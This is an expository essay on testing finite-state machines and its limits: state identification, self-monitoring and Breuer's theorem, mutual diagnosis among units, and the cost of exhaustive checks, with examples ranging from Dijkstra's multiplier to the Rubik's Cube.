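All the methods they describe test each entry in the table by bringing the machine to the right state, applying the input and then identifying the state that follows. The last step is easiest with a reliable reset, which lets the tester return to a known state and repeat the path with a different ending. Suppose Moore's machine has a reset to state 1. To test the faulty entry, the tester resets the machine, applies 0, 0 to reach state 2, and then applies the 1 under test. The machine should now be in state 3, but the fault has put it in state 1. Applying another 0 leads to state 4 from either state, so it can't distinguish them. The tester therefore repeats the run with a final 1 instead, which should lead to state 4 and an output of 1, but the faulty machine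 goes to state 3 and outputs 0.

Eighteen short runs like these cover all of Moore's machine, with two for the starting state and two for each of the eight transitions. In general, the total length grows as *pn*³ for a machine with *p* inputs. Resets can be laborious, since some devices need a person to reconfigure them. Turker and colleagues chose and ordered the sequences so that one could often begin where the previous one ended, which cut the resets used for identifying states by an average of 95% on real machines.

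Without a reset, the tester can't easily return to a state to try a second sequence on it. An early method by F. C. Hennie repeats inputs until the machine must have revisited some state, but its sequences can be exponentially long. Yannakakis and Lee (1995), in *Testing Finite-State Machines*, used random choices instead. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the machine to where a given state should be, then tosses a coin to decide whether to check that state or one of its transitions, using a randomly chosen identifying sequence. The test's length is of the order of *pn*⁴ log *n*, and with high probability it catches every faulty machine within the limits. That probability comes from the algorithm's random choices and doesn't depend on how common faults are. Doubling the length squares the chance of failure, so a 1% chance becomes 0.01%.

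A machine that passes such a test has the right table, and the tester knows which state it ended in. Moore's difficulty remains, however, as Yannakakis points out in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*: it may be impossible to verify which state the machine started in.

The limit on the number of states is the assumption most open to doubt. Yannakakis uses a combination lock to explain how relaxing it lengthens the test. If the real machine has *k* extra states, they may lead to a fault that appears only after one particular series of *k* inputs. With *p* possible inputs, the test becomes longer by a factor of *p*^*k*. For example, with two possible inputs, ten extra states make it about a thousand times longer.

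Without an upper limit on the number of states, the task is impossible. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a later experiment. For example, a machine could follow Moore's table for a million steps, counting as it goes, and then output only 1s. A tester who stops before the millionth step sees no difference. According to *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012), Moore's result means that observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states but never that it has no more. A tester therefore needs another source for the upper limit, such as a count of the flip-flops.

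### What a machine needs to experiment on itself

A machine can include a tester that tests another of its parts in this way. The tester has to control that part's inputs, or at least see them, and receive its outputs. It also needs the transition table or a plan worked out from it. Whether the tester can be trusted is a further problem, since it belongs to the same machine.

For Moore's machine, a tester needs only one extra flip-flop to hold the output from before the input, and a three-entry list that converts each pair of outputs into a state. A tester that works by general elimination needs much more memory, because it must record which states are still candidates. At one bit per state, that takes about 131 kilobytes for a part with 20 flip-flops and 137 gigabytes for one with 40. A tester can avoid keeping this record by following a plan prepared in advance, but it must then store the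 plan.

The experiment also interrupts whatever the part was doing. If the tester applies a 0 and sees the outputs 0, 1, Moore's machine is now in state 4. A scan chain can restore the state it reads, but here the tester can't restore the earlier state, because the machine could have been in state 1 or state 3.

Where the flip-flops are readable, an experiment is a poor way to identify the present state, but it is useful as an independent check because it doesn't use the monitor's wiring. If the outputs rule out every candidate state, something is broken. For example, if the flip-flop that stores *a* is stuck at 0, two inputs of 0 produce the outputs 0, 0, 0, which no state in the table gives.

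A monitor can also shorten the experiment. Lee and Yannakakis consider machines with a *status* input, which makes a machine output the name of its current state and stay in that state. If the status input is reliable, the tester can check the table by following every transition once and asking for the status at each step. If it might be faulty, the tester also needs to ask twice in a row on at least one visit to each state. Suppose a machine with four states gives four different names during the test. Each name must belong to exactly one state, so getting the same name twice in a row shows that the first request didn't move the machine. The argument fails if the machine could have a fifth state.

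### States that no experiment separates

No method based on inputs and outputs can tell equivalent states apart. Designers often merge them, as with the two duplicate states of the robotic ant. Lee and Yannakakis note that merging all equivalent states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states.

Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, proves a related result for Turing machines and uses it against machine functionalism, Putnam's proposal that mental states are states of something like a Turing machine. The proposal was appealing partly because it seemed to describe mental states without reducing them to behaviour, since a machine's table defines each state partly by its links to other states.

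Malicki defines a Turing machine's behaviour as the contents of its tape and the position of its head at every step, leaving out the internal state. Two internal states are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour from every possible tape and head position. He proves that for every Turing machine *T* there is another, *T*′, which behaves the same way from its initial state and has no two equivalent internal states.

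Malicki builds *T*′ by redirecting entries in the table, one at a time. If states *q* and *q*′ are equivalent, an entry that leads to *q* can lead to *q*′ instead, and the tape will still look the same at every step. Malicki deletes *q* once no entry leads to it. To make sure the process ends, Malicki puts the states in a fixed order and always redirects entries to the later of the two equivalent states. The initial state comes last, so it is never deleted.

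Suppose that *T* is a correct model of someone's mind. *T*′ accounts for the same behaviour, and an observer could in principle define each state of *T*′ by behaviour alone. Malicki concludes that machine functionalism by itself gives no reason to prefer *T* to *T*′, and so cannot stop mental states from being reduced to behavioural ones.

The theorem doesn't show that *T*′ is the right model. Malicki says that further arguments could favour *T*, and evidence about the brain might provide them. If two different physical conditions corresponded to *q* and *q*′, an anatomist could have reason to count two states even though behaviour shows only one. Malicki doubts that this would easily settle the question, because he thinks nobody has yet given a convincing formal account of a Turing machine's internal structure that could be matched to the brain.

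His notion of behaviour is also broad, since it includes the whole tape at every step. In theories such as Jerry Fodor's, which treat thinking as operations on mental representations, the tape stands for where the mind stores those representations. An outside observer can't see that store, so a reduction to "behaviour" in this sense is much weaker than the one behaviourists wanted.

Even if each state has a distinct pattern of behaviour, it may be impossible to find out which state a machine is in. The pattern covers what the machine would do from every possible tape, but a single run shows only what it does from one. Moore's machine has four states, no two of them equivalent, so it meets the finite-state version of Malicki's condition. Yet no experiment on it can establish that it started in state 1.

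## When the monitor is part of the machine it checks

An internal monitor has to store its results in the machine's own flip-flops, so a complete report on the machine would have to cover those flip-flops too. A technician who tests the machine from outside can avoid this by writing the results in a notebook.

### Counting the readings

Suppose a machine has *n* flip-flops and its monitor uses *m* of them for its record. The whole machine has up to 2^*n* states, but the record has at most 2^*m* readings. If *m* is smaller than *n* and every pattern is possible, 2^(*n*−*m*) states of the whole machine share each reading.

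Moore's four-state machine keeps its state in two flip-flops, *a* and *b*. We can add a third, *r*, as the monitor's record, with a circuit that turns *r* on when the machine enters state 4 and off when it enters any other state. The machine now has eight patterns, but the record has only two readings:

| Record *r* | Patterns of *a*, *b*, *r* with this reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 |
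| 1 | 001, 011, 101, 111 |

A larger record still can't distinguish every state of the machine. If two flip-flops copy *a* and *b* instead, the record has four readings, but the whole machine has 16 states, so each reading still covers four of them. Every flip-flop added to the record doubles both the number of readings and the number of states.

The count includes patterns that should never occur. While the circuit for *r* works, only 000, 010, 100 and 111 can occur. A reading of 1 then leaves only 111, so it identifies the state of the whole machine, including the record. With two copying flip-flops, every reading would identify the whole state.

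But suppose *r* sticks at 1. When the machine enters state 1, the pattern is 001, and the record reads the same as it does for 111. The monitor then falsely reports state 4, and nothing in the record reveals the error. A monitor can therefore determine the whole state of a machine that is working correctly, but only if someone already has grounds for thinking that it is.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds whether the observer is a person or a measuring device, and whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random.

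The proof is short, and the three flip-flops can illustrate each step:

1. The observer is part of the system, so each state of the whole fixes a state of the observer. Breuer calls this the restriction of the whole state to the observer. The restriction of 010 is *r* = 0.
2. After a measurement, the observer's state carries information about the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relational quantum mechanics, by Federico Laudisa and Carlo Rovelli, explains that Breuer represents this with a map. For any set of observer states, the map gives the set of whole states compatible with them.
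3. The map has to be consistent. If an observer state means that the whole is in a certain state, then that whole state must contain that observer state. A reading of *r* = 0 cannot mean 111, because *r* is 1 in 111.
4. At least two whole states have the same restriction, as 000 and 010 do.
5. To distinguish 000 from 010, the observer would need one reading that means 000 and a different one that means 010. Consistency requires both readings to be *r* = 0, so they cannot be different.

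Mayburov (2002), in *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, gives the intuitive reason for the classical case, which is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. In quantum mechanics, the observer also cannot measure all the correlations between itself and an outside system, and only a second apparatus outside both can do so. A simple version of this limit applies to the flip-flops, where the record *r* alone cannot express whether it agrees with *a* and *b*, because agreement depends on how the record relates to the rest of the machine.

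The fourth step is the place to challenge the theorem. If each state the system can be in has a different restriction, the observer can tell them all apart. The monitor with two copying flip-flops can do this while nothing is broken, but the theorem applies again once faults make other patterns possible.

The same reasoning applies below the level of bits. According to *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), a system whose model of itself uses a finite set of encodings cannot distinguish two physical states that share an encoding. The paper attributes this limit to coarse-graining, the grouping of many detailed states into one, rather than to a logical paradox. In a digital machine, the loss of detail is mostly harmless, because designers choose encodings so that the finer differences don't affect the next step. But it matters when a part is wearing out, because a flip-flop whose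 voltage has drifted almost to the threshold still reads as 1, and the drift doesn't appear in the record.

### Arguments from paradox and disturbance

Other proofs rely on self-reference. For example, suppose *r* must be on if the answer to "Is *r* off?" is yes, and off if the answer is no. If *r* is off, the answer is yes, so it should be on. If it is on, the answer is no, so it should be off.

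The proof in Aerts (2005), *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, has a similar structure. Aerts treats an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state indicating "yes" or "no". An observer is perfect for a property if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. Aerts also requires each observer state that tests the property to have a reversed state that gives the opposite answers.

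Suppose the observer examines itself to determine whether it observes one of its own properties perfectly. In the reversed state, the answer should be "no". But that "no" would be correct, which would make the observation perfect, so the answer should have been "yes". Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe all its own properties, and therefore none can perfectly observe its own state.

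Aerts's two requirements are hard to combine. To observe itself perfectly, an observer must answer correctly in every one of its states, so it can't have a state in which its answers are reversed. An engineer could also object to requiring a reversed state. Aerts defends it by arguing that we learn nothing from a "yes" if the answer would have been the same without the property. But an ordinary sensor on flip-flop *a* already passes that test without a second mode that swaps the answers, because it gives "no" whenever *a* is off.

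Aerts accepts that real observers can often observe correctly. But according to the proof, an observer cannot perfectly observe whether its own observation was perfect.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, starts from the idea that measuring something changes it. We can list every measurement a system can carry out, with the outcome each gives when applied to itself. If measurement always changes the outcome, we can define a new measurement that, when applied to any measurement on the list, gives a different outcome from the one listed. The new measurement cannot itself be on the list, because its outcome when applied to itself would then have to differ from itself. So there is at least one self-inspection the system cannot carry out.

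This argument fails if some measurements don't disturb what they measure. Svozil concedes that in classical physics the disturbance could in principle be as small as we like, for example when the observed part is very heavy and the observing part very light. In quantum mechanics, the two parts must exchange at least one quantum, which sets a lower limit on the disturbance. A monitor that reads an ordinary flip-flop operates far above that limit. Reading the flip-flop may shift its voltage slightly, but it doesn't change the stored bit.

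Breuer's theorem is harder to avoid than either of these arguments because it requires only two states of the whole system that look the same from the observer's part, with no reversed state or disturbance. Its conclusion is fairly modest, since it doesn't apply to several useful kinds of report.

### What a monitor can still report

A monitor can report a state class, as *r* does, or the machine's logical state if its record is large enough. Putnam's question about how a Turing machine ascertains that it is in state A concerns a row of the machine table, so answering it doesn't require a report on every part of the machine.

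A monitor can also keep a snapshot of an earlier state. Suppose the machine with *a*, *b* and *r* has three more flip-flops for storage, all cleared to 0. At the next tick, they copy *a*, *b* and *r*. The snapshot then gives the complete earlier state of all six flip-flops, because the storage was known to hold 000. Without the clearing, the eight possible snapshots could not have distinguished all 64 possible earlier states. Breuer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns present states and the snapshot records an earlier one.

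A delay also removes the paradox about *r*. If a circuit flips *r* at each tick, then *r* correctly indicates whether it was off one tick earlier.

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study what obtaining past and present information requires of an observer in a deterministic model of classical particles. The observer is a physical system, and some or all of its state serves as its record. It learns about an object by interacting with it.

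One possible interaction swaps the states of the object and the observer's equipment. If the observer's whole state counts as its record, the observer now has a perfect record of the object's earlier state. But the object has taken on the equipment's old state, so repeating the measurement would give a different result.

Gonda and colleagues therefore also consider repeatable measurements, which give the same result when done again. Here the result depends on how much the observer knows about the starting state of its equipment:

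- With no information about it, the observer learns nothing.
- With partial information of the kind they study, it can learn at most half of the object's variables.
- With complete information, it can learn the object's exact state.

The limit of one half holds even if the observer's record covers its entire state. It depends on whether the observer starts with equipment in a known condition, and no process in the model can make an uncertain starting state more definite. Computers don't have this restriction, because a circuit can clear a register whatever it held before. The snapshot example relies on this for its cleared storage.

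Unlike the internal monitor, an outside tester with a scan chain can read *a*, *b* and *r* and see that 001 is an error. The tester's account leaves out the tester's own state, but this doesn't matter for repairing the machine. It matters more in cosmology, where nobody can stand outside the system. Laudisa and Rovelli conclude in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a quantum state of the whole universe would contain information that no observer could obtain.

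### Knowing the program and knowing the state

It might seem that a machine cannot contain a complete description of its own program either. The description would be part of the program, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. In fact this is possible, and the following instruction shows the trick:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

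Anyone who follows the instruction produces an exact copy of it. The quoted text serves once as an instruction to print and once as material to quote, so it doesn't need to contain a further description.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this. Suppose every program that a universal computer can run has a number, and some computable procedure turns each program's number into the number of another program. The theorem guarantees that at least one program behaves exactly like the program it is turned into.

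Svozil applies Kleene's theorem to the procedure that turns any number *y* into a program that prints *y* whatever its input. The theorem implies that some program *e* behaves like the program that prints *e*, so *e* prints its own number, which completely describes it.

The University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates the same idea with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a board. The robot can see its whole mechanism in the mirror and copy it onto the board. The copy is outside the robot, so it doesn't have to contain a smaller copy of itself. Programs have no mirror, but they can build a description of themselves much as a single-celled organism reproduces.

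The counting argument doesn't apply to a program, because the program stays the same while the machine runs. Moore's transition table has eight next states of two bits each and four outputs of one bit each, so it fits in 20 bits. A read-only memory could hold those 20 bits whatever state the machine was in, but a record of the present state has to change whenever the state does. When the robot writes on its board, its program stays the same, but the board and the position of its arm change with every stroke.

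A machine can also contain its own program and still lack important information about what it is doing. If flip-flop *a* is stuck at 0, the read-only memory still holds the correct table, but the machine no longer follows it. Svozil points out that even on perfect hardware, a complete description doesn't allow the machine to predict all its own behaviour. No general method can determine from a program and its input whether the program will ever stop.

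If a machine has a copy of its program, a known starting state and a list of all its inputs, it can work out its earlier states by simulating itself. But the simulation takes time and memory, and the machine's state keeps changing while the simulation runs. The result is also reliable only if the hardware has followed the program so far.

### Monitors that need monitors

Since a monitor can fail, a designer might add another to check it. In Moore's machine, a fourth flip-flop *c* could turn on whenever *r* disagrees with *a* and *b*. That would expose the false report in 001, unless *c* was stuck at 0. The machine would then have 16 patterns and the two monitoring flip-flops would have four possible readings, so each reading would still cover four patterns.

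Aerts notes the same regress. A second observer could confirm that the first is perfect, but would then need someone to confirm its own observation. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), an earlier paper on the particle model, gives a physical example. An observer measures an object's position with one of its own particles, and the particle's unknown momentum disturbs the result. The observer could measure that momentum with another of its particles, but the second particle's own unknown momentum would disturb the first particle's position. The extra measurement only moves the uncertainty to a different part of the observer.

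In practice, designers can stop adding monitors once the remaining risk is small enough. Suppose the main circuit and each monitor are faulty 1 time in 1,000, independently of each other, and a working monitor always catches a fault in the part it watches. With one monitor, a fault in the circuit goes unnoticed 1 time in a million, when the monitor is faulty too. A second monitor reduces this to 1 in a billion.

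The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the circuit and its monitors fail independently. If a power fault silently disables the circuit and all its monitors 1 time in 100,000, faults will go unnoticed at least that often, however many monitors there are. With these figures, the second monitor is almost useless, and a separate power supply for the first would help far more. A self-checking checker needs fewer layers of monitoring because its own faults show up on its output wires, but some other part still has to read those wires.

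### Units that test each other

Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien considered a system of units that test one another, rather than a stack of monitors, in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1967). No unit has to be trustworthy from the start.

In their model, each test ends in a pass or a fail. A working unit always gives the correct result, but a faulty one can give either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. Someone then collects all the results and tries to identify the faulty units, assuming there are at most *t* of them.

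Take three units in a ring, where A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and suppose at most one is faulty:

| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | either | pass | fail |
| B | fail | either | pass |
| C | pass | fail | either |

Any two rows differ in at least one column where both results are fixed, so the results always identify the faulty unit. For example, suppose A fails B, B passes C and C fails A. If B were faulty, C would have passed A, and if C were faulty, A would have passed B. So A must be the faulty unit, and its result for B is unreliable.

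Two units are not enough. If A and B each fail the other, either could be the faulty one.

In general, finding up to *t* faulty units takes at least 2*t* + 1 units. Suppose there are only 2*t*, split into two groups of *t*, and every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. This would happen if the first group worked and the second was faulty, provided the faulty units happened to pass each other and fail the working ones. It could also happen with the groups reversed, so nobody could tell which group to replace.

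Diagnosis requires the right arrangement of tests as well as enough units. Each unit needs at least *t* others to test it. With fewer, all its testers could be faulty at once and give the same results whether the unit worked or not. For two faults, five units in a ring are enough if each tests the next two, for ten tests in all.

The regress partly remains, because something still has to collect and interpret the results. The units can share this job. Suppose A is faulty and the other two work. B's test finds that C works, so if B is working, C must be too, and B can rely on C's result that A has failed. B reaches the right answer by assuming that it works itself, which it cannot establish this way. A might make the same assumption about itself and wrongly conclude that B is faulty. But if only A's testing equipment has failed, A can still identify itself as the faulty unit, provided it can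 read all three results and apply the table.

The diagnosis also assumes that at most one unit is faulty. Suppose A and B are both faulty in the ring of three. A might pass B, and B might fail C, while C correctly fails A. These results match the row for a fault in C, so a technician who trusted the table would replace the only working unit.

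## Working out whether every state can be checked

Three units, each working or faulty, have only eight combinations, so an engineer can list them all and see which would mislead a technician. An exhaustive check of a whole machine has to cover every state, or every state with every input. A short calculation shows in advance whether anyone could finish it.

### Estimating the time

The calculation has four steps:

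1. Count the bits that store the state. With *n* bits, there are up to 2^*n* states.
2. Count how many of those states the machine can reach.
3. Multiply by the number of inputs, if the check has to try each input in each state.
4. Divide by the number of checks per second.

Moore's machine has two flip-flops, four reachable states and two inputs, so there are eight combinations of state and input to check. Adding an input wire doubles the number of checks, as does adding a flip-flop. A controller with 20 flip-flops and 12 input wires has 2^20 states and 2^12 inputs, which makes 2^32 checks.

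| Bits of state and input | Cases | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 seconds |
| 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 54 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 7 months |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |

One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits and has about 10^2466 states. Faster equipment makes little difference at that scale, because a tester that runs a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more bits.

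The second step can make a much bigger difference. A machine with 64 flip-flops, exactly one of which is on at any time, has 64 valid states out of 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns. A tester can find the reachable states by starting from the initial state, trying every input, and listing each new state until no more appear. But this search takes about as long as the check itself, so an estimate made beforehand has to come from knowledge of the design. The search also leaves out patterns that only a fault could produce.

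A billion checks a second is often optimistic. If the tester loads and reads the controller's 20 flip-flops through a scan chain, each check takes 21 ticks. Shifting in a new state while the last result shifts out takes 20, and the step under test takes one. At a billion ticks a second, the full test takes 90 seconds instead of 4. The tester also needs the right answer for every case, and computing it can take longer than the machine's step.

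### Dijkstra's multiplier

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this calculation in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) for a computer at his university. It had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. In a talk, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed 2^14 multiplications a second. That gives 2^40 seconds, which he rounded to 30,000 years.

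The circuit would therefore perform only a tiny fraction of the multiplications it was supposed to get right during its working life. Its users still needed all of them to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. A programmer who writes "the product of *x* and *y*" doesn't know the values, and Dijkstra argued that the programmer shouldn't have to. Testing a sample wasn't enough, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases.

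The problem is worse in large systems. Dijkstra estimated that if each of *N* components has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that the whole system is correct is roughly *p*^*N*. For 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is about 37%.

Dijkstra concluded that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His argument applies to mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box. His remedy was to look inside and use the mechanism's structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. He admitted that this reasoning often becomes so long that bugs remain anyway.

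Taken literally, the line is too strong, because a completed exhaustive check does show that the cases it covers contain no errors. Dijkstra's own example could now be checked exhaustively. At a billion multiplications a second, all 2^54 would take seven months, or five hours on a thousand processors. But multipliers have grown too. One that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which would take about 10^22 years to check at a billion a second. Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that people had already responded to a thousandfold increase in computing power by choosing harder problems.

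His count also assumes that the multiplier has no memory. If one bit left over from the previous multiplication could affect the next, the number of cases would double to 2^55.

### Limits from physics

Physics limits how much these numbers could change with faster hardware. Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang.

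The estimate starts from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which limits how many operations a system can perform each second. The limit is 2*E*/π*ħ*, where *E* is the system's energy and *ħ* is a constant from quantum mechanics. Lloyd took the density of matter, *ρ*, as about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and the age of the universe, *t*, as about 10^10 years. Multiplying *ρ* by the square of the speed of light, *c*, gives the energy in each cubic metre. Multiplying that by the volume light could have crossed, about (*ct*)^3, gives the total energy. Multiplying again by *t* and dividing by *ħ* gives the number of operations:

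*ρc*^5 *t*^4 / *ħ* ≈ 10^120

A machine with 400 bits, or 50 bytes, has 2^400 states, which is about 2.6 × 10^120. Even if each check took a single operation, a computer made of all the matter in the universe could not have checked them all by now.

Lloyd's figure is rough because he ignored factors such as 2π, but an error in it would barely change the limit in bits. If the true number of operations were a thousand times higher, the limit would rise by about ten bits. In his formula, the total grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times as old would add fewer than seven bits.

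Storage would run out earlier. Lloyd calculated that matter could hold about 10^90 bits, enough for one mark per state of a 299-bit machine. Including gravity raises this to 10^120 bits, but he treats that figure as provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. By comparison, he estimated that all man-made computers performed no more than 10^31 operations, or about 2^103, over two years around 2001.

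These limits apply to checking states one at a time, but a single proof can cover all of them. For example, in a chain of 400 flip-flops where each takes its neighbour's value at every tick, the bit at one end comes out of the other end after 400 ticks. A few lines are enough to prove this for all 2^400 states.

### Why a finite machine must repeat itself

Suppose a machine with *N* states runs without outside input, or receives the same input at every step. After *N* steps it has made *N* + 1 visits to states, counting the one it started in, so it must have visited at least one state twice. The state and the input determine what happens next, so whatever followed the first visit also follows the second, and the machine repeats the same cycle forever. With a constant input of 0, for example, Moore's machine goes from state 3 to 4, 2 and 1, then keeps repeating 4, 2 and 1.

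This makes it possible, in principle, to decide whether a finite machine will ever halt. If it hasn't halted after *N* steps, it never will. Alan Turing's proof that no general method can decide whether a program halts is consistent with this, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory, which can run forever without repeating a configuration.

Marvin Minsky explained the repetition argument in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), and warned against relying on it. His example was a computer with a million two-state parts, or about 125 kilobytes of memory. The number of its states is a 1 followed by about 300,000 zeros. Minsky wrote that even if the machine ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, it could take so long to complete one cycle that the ages over which galaxies evolve would be nothing in comparison. He suspected that arguments based chiefly on a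 state diagram being finite "may not carry a great deal of significance".

Real computers are finite, so Turing's proof does not strictly apply to them, but this doesn't help in practice. A program that only adds 1 to a 64-bit register will return to its starting state, but at a billion steps a second that takes 585 years. Waiting to find out that a one-kilobyte machine will never halt could take 10^2466 steps.

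Those figures are for the longest possible cycles, and some machines repeat much earlier. A program caught in a short loop that changes nothing returns to the same state within a few steps, which a monitor can detect. In a machine with a random transition table, the first repeat would come after about 1.25 × √*N* steps on average. For 64 bits that is 5.4 billion steps, or about five seconds. But real designs are not random, and many contain counters, which are meant to go a long time without repeating.

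Outside inputs also weaken the argument. With the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, Moore's machine starts in state 1, returns to it after three steps, and then goes to state 3, although it went to state 4 the first time. A repeated state shows that a machine is in a permanent cycle only if the inputs repeat as well. If the inputs come from a second finite machine that runs on its own, the two together count as one finite machine, but its number of states is the product of theirs.

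### Marking off the states

A machine that moves through its states in no known order can record which ones it has visited by setting aside one bit for each state and turning it on at the first visit. A machine with *n* flip-flops needs up to 2^*n* of these bits, as many as a tester needs for a list of candidate states. For 64 flip-flops, that is 2.3 million terabytes.

The machine can't keep such a record of all its own states, because the marks add new states, as a monitor's record does. Four marks would give Moore's machine six bits and up to 64 patterns, so a complete record would take 64 more marks. Since 2^*n* is always larger than *n*, adding marks never makes the record complete.

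A tester that can load states in numerical order needs no marks. It only has to store the number of the state it has reached, because it has already checked every lower one. This number takes *n* bits, kept outside the part under test.

When the machine's input is constant, *cycle detection* saves nearly as much memory. A method usually credited to Robert Floyd uses two copies of the machine. Both start in the same state, and in each round one takes one step while the other takes two. Once both are inside the cycle, the fast copy gains one step every round, so they must eventually be in the same state.

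Suppose both copies of Moore's machine start in state 3 and receive only 0s. Over three rounds, the slow copy moves through states 4, 2 and 1, while the fast copy ends the rounds in states 2, 4 and 1, so they meet in state 1. If one copy waits there, the other takes three steps to return, so the cycle contains three states. To find where the cycle begins, the tester puts one copy back in state 3, leaves the other in state 1, and moves both one step at a time. They meet after one step, in state 4, so the cycle begins there. The tester has now established, without marking any state, that the run visits one state before the cycle and three inside it, which are all four of the machine's states.

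For a machine with 20 flip-flops, the two copies, the starting state and a step counter take about 80 bits, compared with 1,048,576 for the marks. Richard Brent devised a version that needs only one running machine. His version saves the state at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and compares each new state with the latest saved one. In the run above, it saves state 4 at step 4, and the machine returns to that state at step 7, so the cycle length is three.

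Cycle detection saves memory but not time, since the machine still has to go around the whole cycle. It also follows only one path, so a tester who wants to try both inputs in every state has to keep track of the branches and may still need the marks.

### Testing every 32-bit number

Programmers have exhaustively checked functions of a single number, such as sine and square root. Computers usually store fractions in a floating-point format, which has a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The 32-bit version has 2^32 bit patterns. Of these, 2^24 represent infinities or invalid results, which leaves 4,278,190,080 ordinary numbers.

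Bruce Dawson wrote *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!* (2014) in response to a function for rounding numbers up. Its developer had advertised it as correct, but it gave wrong answers for many inputs, including the number 1. According to Dawson, testing all four billion bit patterns takes about 90 seconds.

The developers of the Rust programming language have a test that goes through every 32-bit pattern in order and writes each number out as text. It takes about an hour, 40 times as long as Dawson's figure, so the speed depends heavily on the work done for each pattern. The test's documentation describes testing larger formats this way as infeasible. At the same speed, the 64-bit patterns would take 2^32 hours, or about 490,000 years.

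Mikaitis and Rizyal (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, tested 24 functions in the programming language Julia on a computer with 168 processor cores. They compared each answer with a more precise calculation and measured the error in units of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. Perfect rounding to the nearest number keeps the error to at most half a gap. The worst errors, in sinh and cosh, were about 2.4 gaps.

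They tested every 32-bit number in the range they chose for each function. For the exponential function, they used inputs from about −103.3 to 88.7, because the correct answer rounds to zero below that range and is too large for the format above it. That is a sensible way to save time, but the test would miss a wrong answer for an input of 200.

Testing every input finds the largest error, which a partial search can miss. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared 13 libraries of mathematical functions. For 32-bit functions of one number, they tried every input, so the largest error they found is the largest there is. Raising one 32-bit number to the power of another has about 2^61 usable pairs of inputs, too many for them to cover with academic resources. They searched for bad cases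 instead, so the true worst error may be larger than the one they found.

The functions have no memory, but the processor they run on stores a setting that controls whether it rounds results to the nearest number, up, down or towards zero. That setting is part of the machine's state, so a full check has to try every input in all four modes. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) presents 24 functions that give correctly rounded results in each mode, for every input in formats of up to 32 bits.

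Testing every input with the processor in one state can miss an error that appears in another. Gladman and colleagues report an example in the chip maker AMD's version of the function tanh. It rounded correctly for every 32-bit input when the processor was set to round to the nearest number. When the processor was set to round towards zero, the function returned exactly 1 for an input of about 9.01. The true value is slightly below 1, so the function should have returned the next number down.

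Gladman and colleagues point out that the same compiled code can also give different results on different processors. Libraries change too. Zimmermann (2026), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, announced a new round of the comparison in August 2026, with more correctly rounded functions in two of the libraries. A completed check covers only one version on one kind of hardware and has to be repeated for each new version.

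### The Rubik's Cube and the use of symmetry

A Rubik's Cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, slightly more than 2^65. Going through them all at a billion a second would take about 1,370 years. In July 2010, Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba and colleagues proved in *God's Number is 20* that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some need all 20. The work took about 35 CPU-years, or about five weeks on 350 processors.

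They first split the positions into 2,217,093,120 sets of 19,508,428,800 each, so that one set would fit in a PC's memory. At one bit per position, a set takes 2.4 gigabytes, while the whole cube would take 5.4 million terabytes.

Rokicki and colleagues then used symmetry to skip most of the sets. Turning a scrambled cube upside down doesn't make it any harder to solve, so a solution for one position also settles every turned version of it. They found that 55,882,296 sets were enough to cover every position once they took symmetry into account. Their program therefore worked through about 1.1 × 10^18 positions, or 2.5% of the total, and the proof covers the rest by symmetry.

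They also saved time by accepting any solution of 20 moves or fewer for each position, without trying to find the shortest. The program handled a whole set in about 20 seconds, or close to a billion positions a second.

The 20-move result counts a half turn of a face as one move. *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* reports that the number is 26 if a half turn counts as two. The calculation took about 29 CPU-years, and the paper describes every position as "essentially solved".

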